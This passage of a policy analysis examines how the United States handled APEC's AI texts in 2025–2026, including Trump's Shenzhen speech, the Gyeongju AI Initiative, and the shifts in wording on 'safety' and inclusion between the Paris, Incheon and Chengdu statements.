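
Trump did attend the next Leaders' Meeting. He arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Trump arrives in Shenzhen for APEC meeting* (2026), and spoke to the other leaders the following day. A picture in the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) shows him in the front row for the group photograph with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin.

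APEC was probably not the main event in 2026. Trump, Xi and Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in the same city later on the day of the leaders' session, with nuclear arms, Ukraine and the Middle East expected on the agenda. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) wrote in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that the meeting overshadowed the summit. In 2025, the meeting Trump cared about took place before APEC's leaders gathered, and he left once it was over.

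Trump's short speech contained his most direct known statement on AI to APEC's leaders. He called the technology "super intelligence", the administration's new official term. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opened with AI, said he was proud that the United States led the world in it, and called it the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution. He then promised to oppose, and not to allow, regulation meant to control or stifle it.

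Reports differ on what kind of regulation Trump vowed to block. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports "globalist regulation", and Anadolu also uses "globalist", as do Castillo and Kurtenbach. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". "Robust" would mean he opposed strict rules of any kind, including American ones, while "globalist" limits his objection to rules that come from international bodies. "Globalist" is more likely to be correct, since more outlets report it and it fits what his officials had been saying for over a year.

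Trump also acknowledged AI's risks, which his officials had seldom discussed at length in speeches to international audiences. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He did not propose a way to manage them, and IANS noted that the excerpts from the pool contained no new order, bill or rule.

Xi spoke to the same leaders and called for more use of AI in industry, better cross-border data flows and closer cooperation on digital infrastructure. He pledged $20 million for APEC cooperation in areas including digital technology, clean energy and small business, the same amount Mace had announced earlier in the year for the adoption of American AI. Xi also said AI must remain under human control and called for international cooperation on its safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,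 2026).

Officials had already reached agreement before the two speeches. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the Senior Officials' Meeting that year, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focused on deploying it safely and applying it responsibly (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). Two days later the leaders adopted a joint document, the Shenzhen Outlook, which Xinhua published that evening (*Full text*, 2026). Trump had promised that morning to stop globalist regulation of AI, and his government joined the consensus on the document the same day.

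## What the US accepted in APEC's AI texts

By the end of 2026, the United States had accepted APEC texts on AI under two chairs, South Korea and China. None of the texts requires a government to regulate AI or to stop regulating it. The AI Initiative that leaders adopted in Gyeongju is the most detailed, and it requires very little of a government that prefers to act alone.

### What the AI Initiative asks of governments

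APEC (2025) published the initiative as a text of six paragraphs covering the years 2026 to 2030. The leaders set three objectives: economic growth through AI innovation, wider participation through cooperation and training, and investment in AI infrastructure and the energy to run it. They then listed actions under three goals:

- **AI transformation.** Governments are to exchange policies, consider reviewing their own readiness for AI, and explore partnerships with companies, especially small ones.
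- **Skills.** Governments are to support training for officials, workers, businesses and the general public.
- **Infrastructure.** Governments are to attract investment in data centres, cloud computing, power sources and electricity grids.

Most of the verbs are mild, such as "encourage", "promote", "explore" and "share". The firmest wording is that economies "should enhance efforts" to create good conditions for investment in AI infrastructure. This suits American companies that sell chips and cloud services, but it equally suits their Chinese competitors and any economy that wants to host data centres.

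The reviews of each economy's readiness are voluntary. The initiative has a yearly progress review at a joint meeting of two existing groups of officials, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group. A final review follows in 2030, after President Trump's term ends. Because the leaders set no numerical targets, the reviewers can record what governments have done but have little to measure it against.

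The leaders did not create a regulator or a new APEC body. South Korea is setting up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information-sharing, but the other leaders only "acknowledge" its decision to do so. South Korea alone will fund and run the center, so the United States does not have to pay for it or supervise it.

The leaders also acknowledged "different approaches" to AI policy. The phrase covers South Korea's general law on AI, China's controls on content and the American dislike of regulation. They promised to take into account the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations" but did not name any, so each government can decide which ones are appropriate.

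The initiative leaves out several points that American officials had argued for during the year. It contains no warning about censorship, ideological bias or technology from authoritarian states, no preference for American products, and no call for governments to deregulate. China would have been very unlikely to accept a text that included these points.

### How the wording changed from Paris to Gyeongju

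The digital and AI ministers had adopted their own statement in Incheon three months earlier, 12 days after the White House released the AI Action Plan. In the version APEC (2025) published, the ministers wrote about safety several times. They wanted technology to be used responsibly in order to "mitigate risks" and called for "robust policy and risk management strategies" to protect people and businesses from digital threats. The leaders used neither "safety" nor "risk" in the AI Initiative.

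| Subject | Paris statement, February 2025 (US refused) | Incheon statement, August 2025 (US accepted) | AI Initiative, November 2025 (US accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired qualities | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" | "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" |
| Dangers | Risks to the integrity of information | Risks to safety, trust, reliability and accessibility | Unspecified "challenges" |
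| International bodies | UN dialogue and scientific panel | "applicable digital governance mechanisms" | Unnamed specialised organisations |
| Inclusion and sustainability | "inclusive"; "sustainable for people and the planet" | "sustainable growth for all" | Benefits "for all"; "sustainable" describes only investment |

The general declaration that leaders adopted the same day (APEC, 2025) covers AI mainly in paragraph 15. It lists the same four qualities as the initiative, in the same order and again without "safety".

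The omission was probably deliberate, because the drafters evidently worked from the Incheon statement. They copied its sentence about upgrading digital infrastructure in an energy-efficient way almost word for word. The leaders' text refers to "secure, accessible and reliable" ecosystems, whereas the ministers' heading referred to a "Safe, Secure and Reliable" ecosystem.

In discussions of AI, "safety" usually means preventing a system from causing harm, including by accident, while "security" means protecting it from attack or theft. Dropping "safety" narrows the text, although "trustworthiness" and "reliability" partly overlap with it in meaning. The change is smaller than it may look because the Incheon ministers were writing about digital technology in general and had not proposed safety tests for advanced models or any other specific measure.

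The ministers in Incheon named several earlier APEC programmes, including the La Serena Roadmap for Women and Inclusive Growth and the Bangkok Goals on the Bio-Circular-Green Economy, a plan for greener growth. The leaders named neither of these in the initiative or the declaration. They referred instead to past work to "promote economic empowerment for all" and to create conditions for "resilient economic growth". These phrases seem to describe the same programmes without the words "women", "inclusive" and "green".

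Readers of press summaries can miss these choices. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the leaders had committed to "inclusive and sustainable growth", but neither of the leaders' two texts contains the word "inclusive". The declaration uses "safe" only in passages about corruption and disasters.

### The texts of 2026

China, which had signed the Paris statement, was chair when APEC's digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers restored some of what the leaders had left out. They acknowledged risks, including data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI", and said they wanted a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment".

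In other respects the Chengdu ministers followed the Gyeongju pattern. They repeated the phrase about "different approaches" and did not mention the UN or use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". They asked governments to share AI knowledge and technology voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms", which protects companies from having to share what they own. They also supported "trusted" open-source projects with strong security. China and the United States could both welcome that, because Chinese developers lead in open-weight models and the American AI Action Plan favours such models.

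A day later, an APEC forum on AI, also in Chengdu, issued its own statement. APEC (2026) described its purpose as AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, has "AI safety" where APEC's release has "secure". Business leaders and researchers attended alongside ministers, so the statement is weaker evidence of what the US government would accept.

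Translation may explain some of this confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". AsiaOne reported that Chen Xu spoke in Shenzhen of the "safe deployment" of AI, and he may have used a word that APEC's English texts translate as "secure".

Agreement on the leaders' documents was not assured before the Shenzhen summit. The Lowy Institute's *APEC's modest agenda*, published on 2 November, warned that members had little time left to bridge their divisions. EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reported that China was seeking support for a statement on both safe and trusted AI and the wider use of AI in health care, education and energy.

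On 19 November the leaders adopted a separate technology statement, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026), but its title does not mention AI. If this is the statement China had proposed, its subject had become broader, at least in the title.

The Chinese version of the leaders' main document, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), mentions artificial intelligence only three times: in the title of the AI Initiative, in the name of a ministerial meeting and in a warning about people who misuse AI for malicious purposes. Elsewhere the leaders wrote about "digital and emerging technologies". They promised a responsible, people-centred approach and supported market-oriented practices.

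Writing "emerging technologies" would have let the leaders avoid an argument over the new American term, "super intelligence". The timing is consistent with this explanation, because the Chengdu ministers still wrote freely about AI in July, but no negotiator has publicly given it as the reason.

The leaders also called the document an "outlook", which sounds less like a commitment than "declaration". *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, noted that this broke with the custom of issuing a "declaration".

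### Who was responsible for the wording

On trade, there is direct evidence of American pressure. Press reports describe US opposition to language on the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Gyeongju, and President Lee said trade was the main dispute in talks that ended only at 7:30 a.m. on 1 November. The resulting declaration was cautious. In it, the leaders "note the various discussions on the current state and future of global trade" without taking a position on them. They left out the WTO's role again in Shenzhen, according to *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026), a report on the Japanese site Nippon.com.

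There is no comparable evidence on AI. No public draft, negotiator's account or press report shows that the United States asked for the removal of "safety" or any other word from the AI Initiative. American influence on the AI wording can therefore only be inferred, and the inference is more convincing for some words than for others.

The best evidence of American influence on the texts concerns language about inclusion and the environment. American negotiators reportedly opposed such language in Paris, and the administration was removing similar language from its own policies. "Inclusive" had long been a standard word in APEC, and its 2024 summit under Peru had the theme "Empower. Include. Grow." After Trump returned to office, the word disappeared from the main AI texts under both South Korea and China, although both had signed a statement in Paris with "inclusive" in its title. Two hosts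 with such different interests probably would not both have dropped the word unless another member objected, and the United States is the member most likely to have done so.

The case that American officials objected to the word "safety" in Gyeongju is weaker. Vance had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word from the name of its AI Safety Institute. But American officials accepted "safety" in Incheon in August 2025 and "safe" in Chengdu in 2026. If they did object in Gyeongju, they were not consistent, though they may have been stricter about a text for leaders than about one for ministers.

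South Korea could also have made the change itself. It wanted investment in data centres and a regional role for its new centre, so it had its own reasons to present AI as a source of growth. Its officials had also heard Kratsios speak in Incheon and at the UN, and could have removed words they expected the United States to oppose before it objected. In that case the United States would have influenced the text without requesting a change, and there would be no objection for reporters to find.

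Casey Mace has said that the United States played "a key role". This is plausible if he meant the negotiations, because every sentence needed American consent, but it would be misleading as a claim of authorship. The Incheon ministers credited the work on the initiative to "the leadership of Korea", Lee promoted the initiative personally, and the only new institution mentioned in it is Korean.

### Was it the first AI agreement to include the US and China?

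The South Korean government described the initiative as the first leader-level agreement on AI to include both the United States and China. That is true only in a narrow sense. At the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, which Trump and Xi both attended, the leaders welcomed a set of non-binding AI Principles and attached them to their declaration.

South Korea can reasonably reply that the G20 leaders only endorsed principles that ministers had drawn up, mostly from an OECD text. The APEC leaders adopted a separate document on AI in their own name. It could defensibly be called "the first stand-alone AI text adopted by leaders including those of the US and China", although Bessent was sitting in for Trump when they adopted it.

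The Atlantic Council's broader version of the claim is inconsistent with earlier agreements. The United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI by consensus, with China's support.

The Osaka principles include "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" and "robustness, security and safety". The first Trump administration thus accepted in 2019 much of the vocabulary that the second reportedly tried to remove in Paris.

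### Why the US accepted Gyeongju after refusing Paris

The simplest explanation is that the United States found the Gyeongju text more acceptable. It omits the UN initiatives, human rights and the environmental effects of AI, and it presents the technology mainly as a source of growth. The two documents differ more in wording than in aims, since both are meant to narrow digital divides, help workers adapt and spread the benefits of AI widely. American officials seem to have objected less to those aims than to how the French hosts worded them and the institutions attached to them.

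The choice of forum may also have mattered. Kratsios had praised APEC as a forum for economic growth, whereas the Paris summit belonged to a series that had begun with AI safety. But in February 2026 the United States endorsed the declaration of the series' next summit, in New Delhi, which called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary projects. China endorsed it too. The administration was evidently willing to join a broad AI declaration outside APEC, even though Kratsios told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance.

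The United States had more reason to accommodate South Korea as a host than France. South Korea was a military ally negotiating with it over tariffs and investment, and Trump had just visited. Rejecting Lee's main technology project that week would have been awkward. However, a friendly host cannot have been essential, because the United States later accepted the Chengdu statement and the Shenzhen outlook from China, its main competitor in AI.

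Refusal would also have had greater consequences at APEC than in Paris, because under APEC's consensus rule it would have blocked the initiative for everyone. But the same rule let American negotiators insist on changes to individual sentences, so they had less need to refuse. In New Delhi they had no such veto and could have abstained without blocking the others, as in Paris, yet the United States still joined.

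Timing may explain part of the difference. The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump's inauguration. His officials had inherited a negotiation that began under President Biden, and they had not yet written an AI strategy. By November 2025 they had the AI Action Plan and had spent months telling other governments what they would oppose, so South Korea had far better guidance on the US position than France did.

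The content of these texts explains which ones the United States accepted better than the host or forum does. The administration accepted "safety" and "sustainable growth for all" in Incheon, and a warning about the misuse of AI in both Chengdu and Shenzhen, so the pattern can't be reduced to a list of forbidden words. The APEC texts all leave each government free to set its own AI policy and give no new authority to an international body. The veto helped the United States keep them that way, but the New Delhi example suggests that it would also join a declaration it could not block if the commitments were light enough.
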